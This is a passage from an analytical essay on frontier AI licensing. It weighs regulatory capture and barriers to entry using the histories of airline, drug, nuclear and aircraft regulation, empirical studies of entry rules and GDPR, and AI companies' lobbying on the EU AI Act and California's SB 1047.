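| Aircraft designs | Each design and its production | Very few makers of large airliners | Excellent, until two crashes in 2018 and 2019 | Considerable | The crashes and a 2020 law |

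### Airlines under the Civil Aeronautics Board

In 1938 Congress created the first full system of federal airline regulation, covering prices, routes and safety, as Navasarkian recounts in *Economic Regulation of the Commercial Aviation Sector* (2022). President Roosevelt divided the work between two agencies in 1940. The encyclopedia article *Civil Aeronautics Board* explains that the CAB handled economic regulation, while a separate agency, a forerunner of today's Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), handled most safety matters.

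The board let the 16 airlines already flying keep their routes. Over the next four decades it turned down nearly 100 petitions from would-be competitors, and it never approved the new trunk airline whose absence Stigler noticed. It did license some small carriers for minor routes. Established airlines also needed permission to expand. According to EBSCO's account of the system, the board asked whether a route needed more service and, if so, which airline should provide it, and neither question was about safety.

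Passengers paid higher fares as a result. The board had no authority over airlines that flew within a single state, and in California and Texas those airlines charged roughly half as much as the board's licensees did for similar distances. This is better evidence than a comparison of fares before and after deregulation, because jets had already been making flying cheaper for years. The licensed airlines could not compete on price, so they spent some of the extra money on more flights and better meals, and in the early 1970s they flew with about half their seats empty.

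The board began the reform itself in 1975, when it started to give airlines more freedom to offer discounts and serve new markets, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Ensuring Competitive Pricing of Commercial Aviation*. Alfred Kahn, an economist who became chairman in 1977, went much further. Congress removed the limits on entry and pricing in 1978, and the board closed at the end of 1984. The board had protected incumbents for decades, but it helped to abolish itself once presidents appointed different people to run it. That is hard to explain if the industry had complete control.

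Dozens of airlines started up after 1978, and many failed. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Deregulation and Its Consequences* attributes the fall of People Express in 1986 to competition from the big carriers. Later mergers left four airlines with most of the domestic market, which shows that an industry can become concentrated without a licensing board. Passengers still kept many of the savings from deregulation.

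Congress abolished one of the airline industry's two licences but kept the other, the FAA safety certificate that every new airline needed. Many new airlines entered the market. Some people had feared that competing airlines would skimp on maintenance, but the rate of fatal accidents kept falling. This is the best evidence in any of the four histories that a safety licence need not close a market to newcomers.

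Critics of AI licensing usually cite the board without separating the two licences. *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), Erick Erickson's column in The Alpena News, lists the airlines' control of the board as a precedent for what Anthropic wants, and repeats the objection about the cost of audits to start-ups. That cost may well keep out AI start-ups, but the board rejected new airlines that were willing to pay for everything it required, because it thought the market had enough airlines.

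An AI law could repeat the mistake by accident. If it made "the public interest" the test for a license, an incumbent could argue, perhaps sincerely, that another frontier developer would speed up a dangerous race. Limiting the authority to questions of safety would make this argument harder to use, but Amodei's proposals for pacing the whole frontier would make the number and speed of competitors relevant again.

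### Drugs and the Food and Drug Administration

A 1938 law made companies submit evidence of a new drug's safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. The company could go ahead unless the agency objected within 60 days, a period the agency could extend. This gave the FDA a veto rather than a full licensing power, and Amodei's testing principle leaves open which of the two a regulator would have.

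In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's examiner, thought the evidence was poor and kept returning the application as incomplete, which restarted the review period each time. Early in 1961 she read a report of nerve damage in British patients and asked whether the drug was safe during pregnancy. In November German and Australian doctors linked thalidomide to babies born with missing or shortened limbs. The drug harmed around 10,000 children worldwide. Few of them were American, and most of the American cases came from samples the company had given to doctors for about 20,000 patients. The samples were part of a trial that the law barely regulated.

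The thalidomide case is probably the best historical example of a general approval requirement stopping a hazard that nobody had listed in advance. But Kelsey held the drug back because of other doubts, and the evidence of birth defects arrived from Europe during the delay. If every country had delayed the drug, the defects might have come to light only after the delays ended. Similarly, if an American authority delayed an AI model, the delay would produce little new information unless people were using the model elsewhere or the developer had released it to a small group.

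Congress responded in 1962 by unanimously passing amendments that replaced the veto with a true licence. A company now had to submit its plans for human trials, prove with well-controlled studies that the drug worked, and wait for approval. The requirement to prove effectiveness had little to do with the disaster, since thalidomide worked well as a sedative and the FDA was already supposed to check safety.

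The bill's history gives mixed evidence about capture. Its sponsor, Senator Estes Kefauver, set out to lower prices, and an early version would have made companies license their patents to competitors. Senators removed that provision after the industry objected. This is the sort of change Carpenter and Moss would look for, though they would also want documents showing what the companies intended. But the effectiveness requirement survived, even though the American Medical Association and many drug companies had opposed it too.

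In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), Peltzman tried to work out whether the amendments had been worth it. Companies introduced an average of 42 drugs with new active ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman attributed a marked fall in innovation to the cost of complying with the law. Using consumers' willingness to pay and experts' ratings of particular drugs, he estimated that the missing drugs were worth far more than the money patients saved by not buying useless ones. He put the net loss at the equivalent of a 5–10% tax on all drug purchases.

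Reason's *Spotlight* (1976) gives more of his results. The law doubled the cost of developing a drug without reducing the proportion of new drugs that didn't work. Weaker competition added $50 million a year to prices, and the sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented cost a net $300–400 million a year.

The estimate has two weaknesses. New drugs also became scarcer in Britain, which had no comparable effectiveness requirement in the 1960s, so part of the American decline must have had other causes. Chemists may already have made the easier discoveries, for example. The FDA also reviewed about 3,400 products it had cleared between 1938 and 1962 and judged roughly 30% of them ineffective, which is hard to reconcile with Peltzman's finding that few useless drugs were on sale. He could reply that doctors had mostly stopped prescribing those products, in which case little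 money was wasted on them despite their number.

A harder problem is that eight years of data contain very little evidence about rare disasters. If the new law prevented one disaster like thalidomide every 50 years, data from an average year would show almost none of the benefit. The problem would be extreme for frontier AI licensing, because its supporters justify it mainly by catastrophes that have never happened, while the harm from delay would appear in the statistics at once.

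Even so, later evidence supports the view that approval became expensive. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that by 1976 a new drug cost an estimated $24 million to develop, at least ten times as much as in the early 1960s, and took most of a decade instead of a couple of years. A 1977 essay in Cato's archive says that attempts to measure whether the law did more good than harm met an "exceedingly chilly reception" in the policy world.

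**Effects on newcomers.** The FDA has no quota, and anyone with good enough evidence can get a drug approved. But Grabowski and Vernon concluded in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* that regulation was a major reason for rising costs and risks, and that innovation had become more concentrated in large multinational companies. This supports the entry-barrier objection even if the industry never captured the regulator. Small biotechnology firms later became important inventors of drugs, often by selling a promising compound to a large company that could pay for the final trials. AI start-ups might adapt to a licence in the same way and keep inventing, but they would lose their independence from large companies.

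*Peltzman Revisited* examines a more recent change that lowered barriers for makers of generic drugs, which are copies of medicines whose patents have expired. After Congress renewed the fee system for generics in 2017, more companies entered and prices fell. Easier entry somewhat discouraged the invention of new drugs, but consumers gained more from the competition than they lost from this. The paper also argues that a study of the downsides of FDA regulation must count patients who turn to unproven treatments outside the agency's control while they wait for approved ones. The AI equivalent would be customers who switch to an unlicensed model.

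In *Reputation and Power* (2010), Daniel Carpenter argues instead that the FDA's authority comes from its standing with doctors, scientists, patients, politicians and companies, and that its officials act to protect that standing. Kelsey became a national hero for refusing approval. An official who approves a dangerous drug can expect a congressional hearing, whereas hardly anyone notices a good drug that arrives two years late. Carpenter's account explains why the agency was cautious in ways the industry disliked, which a simple theory of capture does not.

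It also explains why the agency changed when delay became visible. In October 1988 AIDS activists surrounded its headquarters to demand faster access to experimental treatments, and the agency created quicker routes for drugs against life-threatening diseases. An AI authority might not face such pressure, because few users would demonstrate for a model they had never tried, although developers would complain and have lobbyists to make their case.

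Carpenter has also shown with a formal model that a regulator can favour established companies without being captured by them. The regulator has seen more of their products, so it can assess them with more certainty and decide sooner. An AI authority would probably know OpenAI's testing methods much better than a newcomer's, and rules on conflicts of interest would not remove that advantage.

**User fees.** By the late 1980s the FDA was taking more than two years to review a typical new drug. Under a 1992 law, companies pay for reviews and the agency promises to meet deadlines. The agency hired more reviewers, and typical review times fell to about a year. The fees now fund most of its drug reviews. A company pays whether or not its drug is approved, which is safer than letting the company choose and pay a private judge. But Congress must renew the law every five years, and the agency negotiates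 the terms with the industry each time. Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before a deadline had more safety problems afterwards than other drugs. The deadlines may therefore have pushed reviewers into some hasty decisions, and a strict time limit meant to protect AI start-ups could carry the same risk.

### Nuclear power and the dispute over its cost

The Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both promoting nuclear power and making sure it was safe, and critics thought it neglected safety. In 1974 Congress split it up, giving licensing to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and giving research and promotion to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. Congress had helped cause the problem by giving the commission both jobs, since an official who went easy on a reactor builder could claim to be following the law. That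 history is a reason to hesitate over the FRONTIER Act, which would put AI oversight in the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is to help American business.

Orders for reactors fell from about 40 in 1973 to four in 1975. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and after 1978 they placed no orders for about 30 years. The collapse was already well under way when the NRC opened in January 1975. Growth in demand for electricity, which had been about 7% a year, slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis. Interest rates also rose, which is especially bad for a plant that takes ten years to build. Utilities cancelled coal plants too, which needed no nuclear licence.

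Regulation was still responsible for a good deal of the cost and delay, particularly when rules changed during construction. AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, an essay by Roger Pielke, cites a study of reactors that were under construction in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Their median costs, before interest, were 2.8 times those of earlier reactors, and they took 2.2 times as long to build. Pielke adds that the number of official guides on design and construction rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Builders sometimes had to tear out finished work and redo it. A 1971 court ruling on environmental reviews affected 88 reactors.

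Other researchers read the cost data differently. About 72% of the rise in construction costs between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs, mainly engineers, supervisors and managers. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, links this to growing regulation, which requires staff to document and inspect the work. But a badly organised project also needs more supervisors. In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (2020), Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues used five decades of data and models of individual components. They found that safety rules explained only part of the rise in the cost of containment buildings, and that workers at recent sites were much less productive than the industry had expected.

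The most recent American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, help separate the explanations. In 2012 the NRC gave them a combined licence for construction and operation, which was meant to settle the rules before most of the building began. They still opened about seven years late, at more than twice the expected cost. Another article from the Cato Institute attributes overruns at recent American, French and Finnish projects to regulation, design choices and mismanagement. That seems right, although nobody has convincingly measured how much each contributed.

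Nuclear power's cheaper rivals also matter. Davis (2011), in *Prospects for Nuclear Power*, argues that high construction costs make nuclear power hard to justify economically in the United States, even ignoring accident risk and waste storage. The start-up NuScale spent about $500 million preparing its application for a small reactor and won the NRC's approval, but it lost its first American project in 2023 because the expected price of the electricity had risen too far.

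Politics complicates the argument. The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* notes that some supporters of nuclear power deny that regulation has made it much more expensive, while some opponents insist that it has. Supporters who want the public to trust reactors have a reason to defend the regulator, and opponents have a reason to portray the technology as hopelessly expensive.

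The licensing system has a good record on accidents. Three Mile Island was the worst accident at an American commercial plant, and researchers have not clearly tied any deaths to it. But utilities that did not build reactors often burned coal, whose smoke kills people every year. As with Peltzman's missing drugs, the regulator's statistics did not count this harm from too much caution.

The clearest lesson for AI is about when new standards take effect. If the release standard changed after a developer got approval for a training run, the developer would be in the position of a utility with a half-built reactor. An AI law could avoid this by applying new standards only to runs that had not yet started, except in an emergency. Training takes months rather than a decade, so fewer rules would change along the way. Adding a safeguard to software is also usually cheaper than rebuilding a concrete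 wall.

The NRC recovers most of its costs through fees on the companies it regulates. Pielke puts the fees for a reactor application in the tens of millions of dollars, compared with thousands for a gas project that needs a federal certificate. A 2024 law capped some of the NRC's fees. Taxpayers could fund an AI authority's reviews of newcomers, which would remove this cost for them without weakening the reviews.

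### Aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

A manufacturer needs the FAA's approval for an aircraft's design and separate approval to produce it. The agency has never had enough engineers to check everything itself, so for more than 50 years it has let manufacturers' employees do some of the checking on its behalf. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft.

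Deaths per 100 million passengers in American commercial aviation fell by 95% in the two decades to 2018. Then two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months of each other, in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it.

The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation in which the committee obtained about 600,000 pages of records. Several of its findings are relevant to who should evaluate AI models.

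Boeing's own representatives gradually took over most of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing, and by November 2016 the company had 79 of 91. An FAA office of about 45 people, only 24 of them engineers, supervised some 1,500 Boeing employees who acted for the agency, or more than 60 for each engineer.

Boeing also influenced how closely the FAA examined MCAS. According to minutes of a 2013 meeting, describing MCAS as a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". Employees planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system instead, and a representative who was supposed to act for the FAA agreed. In March 2016 Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speeds. Hours later the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the officials who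 agreed did not know about the redesign.

In 2015, one representative asked whether MCAS could fail because of a single sensor, and in 2016 one raised concerns about what would happen if it activated repeatedly. They told Boeing but not the FAA, and the rules did not always require them to tell the FAA. In a company survey that year, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had felt "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

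The committee's staff called the result regulatory capture. Of the four histories, this one comes closest to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard, because documents show that Boeing wanted less scrutiny, and in some cases FAA managers overruled their own safety experts in its favour. The evidence isn't conclusive. Congress had encouraged delegation, and experts told a special committee appointed by the Transportation Department that certifying the 737 MAX as an entirely new aircraft would not have made it safer. A Boeing engineer who worked on the plane called that conclusion "utterly incorrect". The capture was probably weak by Carpenter and Moss's definition, since hardly anyone thinks passengers would be better off without certification.

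Penalties had done little to prevent it. In 2015 Boeing settled 13 enforcement cases and investigations with an initial payment of $12 million. Its gross profits exceeded $80 billion over roughly the period when those violations occurred. After the crashes, Congress passed a law in 2020 that limited delegation for safety-critical systems and gave whistleblowers more protection.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) apply this history to AI. They conclude that a company should not certify itself and that an agency without its own expertise can become a rubber stamp. They favour private auditors under public supervision, because governments struggle to match private salaries. They also want rules to stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor, and urge research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

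Unlike Boeing's representatives, the FRONTIER Act's verifiers would report to the government as well as the developer, so a warning could not stop inside the company. But the developer would still choose and pay them. A public body could collect the fees and assign the verifiers, which would remove the developer's choice without costing taxpayers anything.

The bill would not solve the problem of 45 people supervising 1,500 either. A government office that licensed verifiers but could not repeat their tests would have to take their word for the results. It would also need to catch developers that described a major change as a minor one. The 737 MAX was the twelfth variation on a design from 1967, and regulators concentrated on what Boeing said had changed. AI developers routinely build new models from old ones, and if small updates needed no new application, developers would have a strong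 incentive to describe their updates as small.

### How far the histories apply to AI

Much recent writing on AI treats these industries as models to copy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews the work on nuclear power and finds the part on domestic safety rules quite optimistic. It describes "affirmative safety", under which a developer must show that its risks fall below limits set beforehand. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines. Mark and Scher suggest that the FAA's separate approvals for a design and for its production could guide separate decisions on training a model, releasing its weights and offering it online.

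*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes introducing licensing in stages. Developers would first notify the government of large training runs, later submit a structured argument that each run is safe, and perhaps eventually need the kind of approval that rocket launches require. *Certified Safe* (2024) recommends groundwork for governments to finish before applying approval regulation to frontier models.

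Others are less sure that the comparison holds. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of AI systems that companies use internally, discusses aviation and nuclear power only in an appendix. Accidents in those industries tend to be local, whereas harm from AI may spread faster and further and be harder to undo. The study finds closer parallels in dangerous germs, new chemicals and pesticides. Its appendix still contains a useful precedent for licensing a product's internal testing, which might have helped before the attack on Hugging Face. An aircraft maker needs an FAA certificate before it can test-fly a new plane, and a company needs the NRC's permission to build and run a test reactor.

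The most obvious difference between drugs and frontier models is how quickly they lose their market. The FDA aims to review a standard new drug in about ten months, and a patented drug can sell for a decade or more afterwards. A frontier model may lose its lead in a few months, so a ten-month review could use up its entire commercial life. Slow review would also leave people using older models, which might be less safe.

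AI also lacks the tests that make the other licences workable, and Guha and colleagues doubt that an authority could design them. Medical researchers were already running randomised trials when Congress required proof that drugs work. Aircraft engineers can calculate the load that will break a wing. Without such tests, an AI authority would have more discretion, so capture and the kind of reputational caution Carpenter describes could influence its decisions more.

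Withdrawing approval works well for aircraft. The FAA grounded the American 737 MAX fleet in one day in March 2019, after China, the European Union and Canada had already acted. A company that runs a model on its own servers could obey such an order almost as quickly, and could fix the model without visiting customers. But a model's weights, unlike an airliner, can be easily copied, so an order might not reach every copy.

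These histories show how a licence can fail or succeed but not how often, because people remember the Civil Aeronautics Board, thalidomide and the 737 MAX for their drama. Each case also happened once, in one country, while much else was changing, so the effect of licensing is hard to isolate. Choosing other industries would not remove these limitations. The evidence on airline fares is persuasive because fares could be compared with those on flights within California and Texas, which the board did not control. The nuclear dispute continues partly because no American utility could build a reactor without a licence, so no similar comparison exists.

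## Statistical studies of how entry rules change markets

Economists can isolate the effect of an entry rule more easily when rules differ between countries, states or products, or when a rule takes effect on a known date. Most of the studies below find that entry rules keep some competitors out, but they differ on who gains. Researchers have found it much harder to measure whether the rules make anyone safer.

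### Starting a company in 85 countries

Djankov, La Porta and colleagues (2002), in *The Regulation of Entry*, counted the official steps a new company had to complete before it could legally open in each of 85 countries in 1999. Canada required two steps over two business days, while Mozambique required 19 steps over at least 149 business days. The average was about 10 steps and 47 business days, and fees and other official costs averaged nearly half of a year's income per person.

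"The Regulation of Entry" uses the number of steps needed to start a company to test rival explanations of why governments regulate entry. If officials screen new companies to protect the public, countries with more steps should have better products, cleaner water and fewer accidental poisonings. If the rules serve officials or established companies, countries with more steps should have more corruption or weaker competition.

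None of the outcomes supported the first explanation. Among countries with similar incomes, those with more steps had fewer businesses certified to international quality standards, and they had no less pollution and no fewer poisonings. They were also more corrupt. On a scale from 1 (most corrupt) to 10 (least), countries with twice as many steps scored about 1.3 points lower, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.0 to 1.6.

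The findings of Djankov and colleagues count against entry rules but only weakly support Stigler's theory of capture. They found no sign that companies were more profitable in heavily regulated countries, although they call their profit data very crude. Competition looked weaker in those countries, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after they adjusted for income. They prefer what they call the tollbooth view, in which officials create permits so that they can collect something from the people who need them. An AI authority that could hold up a model worth billions of dollars could demand a lot for its approval. In the United States, officials might seek political support instead of bribes.

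The study's main weakness is that it shows only correlations. Corruption may lead governments to require more permits, or a third problem, such as bad courts, may cause both. The result held when the researchers controlled for press freedom and court quality, but they accept that they can't rule out other differences between countries.

The study also provides very little evidence about safety licences, because it followed an imaginary standard company that was exempt from industry-specific rules, including environmental ones. Countries required about 10 steps on average, of which fewer than 0.5 concerned safety, health or the environment. It is therefore unsurprising that extra steps, such as tax forms and notary visits, did not prevent poisonings.

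### Occupational licensing in the United States

Most research on licences proper is about occupations. In *Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market*, Kleiner and Krueger (2013) surveyed a national sample of American workers and found that 29% needed a government licence to do their job. Licensed workers earned about 18% more than otherwise similar workers. Government certification, which lets anybody do the work but reserves a title for those who qualify, was associated with a much smaller difference in pay. This suggests licensed workers earn more partly because the law keeps other people out, not only because they have proved their skill.

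The 18% estimate may be too high, because people who get licences may be more capable in ways that a survey doesn't record. A 2015 review by the Obama administration put the gap at 10–15%.

Kleiner and Soltas (2023), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, studied occupations that some states license and others don't. They estimate that licensing raised wages by about 15% and reduced the number of people in the occupation by about 29%. Workers and consumers together lost about 12% of the value they would otherwise have got from the occupation. Customers were willing to pay more for licensed workers, either because the work was better or because they believed it was, and this offset about 80% of the increase in prices.

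States don't choose which occupations to license at random, so some of the measured effect may come from other differences between the states. The estimates also apply only to occupations that some states license and others don't, which leaves out surgeons, whom every state licenses.

Direct evidence that licensing improves quality is weak. In *Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?* (2000), Kleiner and Kudrle compared the teeth of new Air Force recruits from states with strict and lenient licensing rules for dentists. Dental work was more expensive in the strict states, but recruits from those states did not have healthier teeth. The Obama administration's review of licensing found that most research had not shown that it improves quality or safety, with the caveat that quality is hard to measure.

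One exception is *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020), which found that deaths among mothers fell by about 7% when American states and cities began to license midwives between 1900 and 1940. Many midwives at the time had little training, and a mistake could kill. Licensing is most likely to help when, as in this case, bad practice is common and does serious harm. Supporters of AI licensing can fairly say that the harm would be serious, but they also need to show that developers are leaving out precautions an examiner would require.

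### Approval times for medical devices

Companies need FDA approval to sell high-risk medical devices such as pacemakers. This approval resembles a licence to release a model more closely than a dentist's licence does. Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care and the Regulation of Medical Technology*, collected approval times for 847 of these devices, whose makers applied between 1977 and 2007. She compared the first device of each type with the first rival whose maker applied after the FDA had approved the original.

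The first device waited 7.2 months longer (95% confidence interval about 4.6 to 9.8 months). Stern roughly calculated that the delay added at least 7% to the cost of bringing a device to market. The journal version, *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2016), reports the same delay.

Stern's findings on medical devices contradict the claim that an approval requirement always favours the first company to enter a market. The first company had to show the FDA how to judge a new type of device, and its rivals benefited from what the agency had learned. Once the agency published its criteria for a type of device, it approved later ones faster. Stern found the opposite pattern among 693 drugs, where each later place in the order of entry for a given use added about 2% to the approval time. Drug companies know roughly what evidence the FDA expects, but makers of new devices often don't.

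Stern also concludes, on much weaker evidence, that unfamiliar technology was not the main cause of the delay. In a sample of heart devices, she separated products that involved new technology from those that merely fell into a new FDA category, and only the new category predicted a delay. But her estimate for new technology had a margin of error of about 11 months in either direction, so unfamiliar technology could still matter a great deal.

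Frontier AI resembles the devices more than the drugs, because it has no settled set of tests. An authority would probably spend longest reviewing the first model with a new ability, and the leading developer would bear that delay. A competitor with a similar model could then get approval faster, which would shrink the leader's advantage.

However, the first company to sell a product need not be an incumbent. Stern found that companies short of money were less likely to bring out the first device of a new type. A long review may therefore encourage small companies to imitate and leave new ideas to large ones. Publishing the review criteria early would reduce this effect, if the authority knew what the criteria should be.

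Stern's data include only devices that the FDA approved. If some companies gave up during especially long reviews, the delay for first devices was longer than she measured. First applicants may also have submitted weaker applications, in which case the agency was not responsible for all of the extra time.

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) compares types of medical device for which the FDA loosened its rules with types for which it did not. The number and quality of new technologies rose in the deregulated types relative to the others, especially among small and inexperienced companies. Serious injuries and deaths did not rise measurably. Rogers suggests that manufacturers took more care because the looser rules exposed them to more lawsuits. This is some of the best evidence for Senator Hawley's view that the threat of a lawsuit can substitute for regulation. But the FDA presumably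 loosened the rules for devices it already thought fairly safe, so the result may not apply to the most dangerous products. A manufacturer can also pay for most injuries that a faulty device causes, whereas an AI developer could not pay for the damage from a catastrophe.

Another comparison supports strict approval. European regulators long left the approval of medical devices to private organisations that the manufacturers hired, and these required less testing than the FDA did. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, used the difference to estimate how much testing is worth requiring. They found signs that the stricter American tests produced valuable information for the market. In their model, American policy was indistinguishable from the one with the greatest total benefit, while Europe would have gained from more testing. They thought monitoring devices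 after they went on sale could add further benefit. These conclusions depend on the model's assumptions about what buyers know and want, and on the particular devices studied.

Regulators can also make approval easier for newcomers without lowering the standard. The FDA gives closer guidance to companies whose early results suggest a drug is a major advance against a serious disease. *Regulatory Incentives for Innovation*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, estimates that this programme shortened clinical development by 23%, with no effect on the drugs' later safety record. Less experienced companies benefited most. The FDA picks the drugs, and a promising drug might have moved quickly anyway, so a fair comparison requires similar drugs from outside the programme. Still, an AI authority could offer similar help, perhaps by meeting a start-up before its training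 run to agree on what evidence it will need.

### Europe's data protection law

The European Union began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on 25 May 2018. The law limits how companies may collect and share personal data, and fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. It gives economists a rare chance to study how a costly technology rule affected large and small companies, although it is not a licensing rule.

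For *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, using software that made the visits appear to come from France. They recorded which outside vendors each website used for services such as advertising, hosting and audience measurement. To measure concentration, they calculated each vendor's percentage share of the connections between websites and vendors, squared the shares and added them up. The result ranges from close to zero for a market of many tiny vendors to 10,000 for a monopoly.

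| | Before enforcement | One week after | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors per website, all services | 14.5 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Concentration, all services | 146 | 171 | 146 |
| Advertising vendors per website | 4.4 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Concentration, advertising | 348 | 436 | 367 |

The number of vendors per website fell by about two, with a margin of error of about 0.1. Around three-quarters of the fall happened within days of the deadline, so another cause is unlikely. When websites cut back, they mostly kept the largest vendors. Among websites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival and then dropped one, 98.9% kept Google.

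The law had not told websites to favor large vendors. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites thought these vendors offered a better product or a smaller risk of breaking the law. The websites also seem to have made this choice themselves, since concentration rose whether or not they asked visitors for consent. Similarly, a hospital or bank that feared trouble with a new AI law might drop a small AI supplier even if the law treated every supplier alike.

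A licence could reduce that problem, because customers would no longer have to guess whether the small supplier complied. Under the GDPR, no official approval settled the question. But customers would have a strong reason to buy from someone else while a newcomer waited for its licence.

The overall effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, though advertising remained about 6% more concentrated. The reason for the recovery is unclear. Websites' use of outside vendors had been growing for years, and the researchers had no clean comparison group because nearly every website with European visitors had to follow the law. European regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020. The burden may have been temporary, or websites may have noticed that regulators were not enforcing the rules. Developers would find it harder to ignore an AI authority that had to approve each model.

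*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found much larger effects on new products. It followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It estimates that the law caused about a third of the available apps to leave, and that the number of new ones fell by half in the following months.

According to Janssen and colleagues, the fall in new apps did more harm than the loss of a third of existing apps, many of which had few users. Nobody can tell at launch which new apps will succeed, so if half of them never appear, users lose many that would have turned out well. The researchers estimate with a model that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps. That figure is less certain than the counts of apps, but the counts are also hard to interpret. The law applied to almost the whole store at once,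 so other changes in the app business in mid-2018 could account for part of the drop.

The law may also have reduced investment. Johnson and colleagues cite research that found venture capital for European technology companies fell around the time it took effect. This is probably the closest precedent for the claim that AI rules would drive investors away, but a frontier licence would affect very few companies, whereas privacy rules affect nearly every company with customers.

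Similar estimates for AI laws will take time. California's law on frontier developers took effect only in January 2026, and it requires disclosure, not approval. Any estimate of its effect on investment would rely on less than a year of data, collected during a large investment boom.

### What carries over to a frontier licence

The effects would probably differ in size for frontier AI developers. Many apps are made by one person or a small team, for whom a few thousand dollars of legal advice can be decisive. A frontier developer could easily pay for that, but a delay as long as the one Stern measured would still hurt it.

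Each competitor also matters more when there are fewer of them. An app store changes little when it loses one developer in a thousand, but if a licence kept a fifth company out of a market of four, customers might pay noticeably more, and nobody would know what that company would have built.

The evidence on quality is less relevant to AI licensing than it looks. A bad dentist mostly harms patients, who have some chance of finding out and going elsewhere. Kleiner and Soltas measured customers' willingness to pay, which captures part of what a licence does for those patients. If a terrorist used a model to help start a pandemic, most of the victims would never have been customers of the company that made it. The product's price would not reflect their safety, so a study of this kind would miss most of what an AI licence is supposed to achieve. The studies of midwives and medical devices are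 more relevant because the researchers looked directly at deaths and injuries.

The small number of companies would also make the effect of a licence on entry very difficult to measure. Suppose that two new frontier developers normally appear each year and a licence halves this to one. A researcher would expect to count 10 newcomers in the five years before the law and five in the five years after. Even if the licence had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 30% of the time. Researchers would need roughly 12 years of data on each side to distinguish a halving clearly from chance, and the industry would be very different by then.

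Waiting times would be easier to study, since each developer may apply several times a year. A licensing law could require the authority to publish the date and outcome of every application, including withdrawn ones, which are missing from Stern's data. Researchers could then check within a few years whether newcomers wait longer than incumbents with similar models, although they still could not count the companies that never applied.

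## How AI companies have lobbied on licensing

If established AI companies want licensing in order to keep competitors out, they should push hardest for it when lawmakers are ready to pass a binding licensing law. Altman's request in 2023 is weak evidence of that motive, because Congress was nowhere near passing such a law and OpenAI gave up nothing by asking. What companies did when a law was close is better evidence, though still imperfect, because no American legislature came near to enacting a full licence for frontier developers before December 2026. Several milder binding rules did come close to passing, and the largest companies often tried to stop or soften them.

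### Europe's AI Act

The European Union was already negotiating its AI Act when Altman testified. Perrigo (June 2023) reported in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* that OpenAI had been working to weaken the law while publicly calling for stronger rules.

The main document was a seven-page white paper that OpenAI sent to European officials in September 2022, eight months before the Senate hearing. Officials were considering whether to class general-purpose systems as "high risk", which would impose strict requirements for transparency, traceability and human oversight. OpenAI wrote, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system" (quoted in the Inquirer's *OpenAI Lobbied For Weaker AI Regulations*), but accepted that customers could use the model in high-risk ways. OpenAI was asking Europe to regulate uses and leave the underlying models mostly unregulated. IBM's Christina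 Montgomery took the same position at the Senate hearing, where Altman argued for licensing developers.

The draft that followed no longer contained the earlier language about high-risk general-purpose systems, according to the International Business Times. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, an advocacy group, said OpenAI "got what they asked for". She also said that many big technology companies had made the same argument, so it is hard to know how much OpenAI's paper mattered. The lobbying only partly succeeded, because the Act the EU adopted in 2024 put separate duties on the makers of general-purpose models.

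In May 2023, the month he testified, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He later withdrew the threat, but it suggests that OpenAI had not simply changed its mind about regulation between the white paper and the hearing, even though it released ChatGPT in between. His two positions that month can be reconciled, because the licence he wanted from Congress would have applied only to systems more powerful than any OpenAI was selling, while the European law would have covered products already on the market.

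### California in 2024 and 2025

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued them over catastrophic harm, but they would not have needed approval to release a model.

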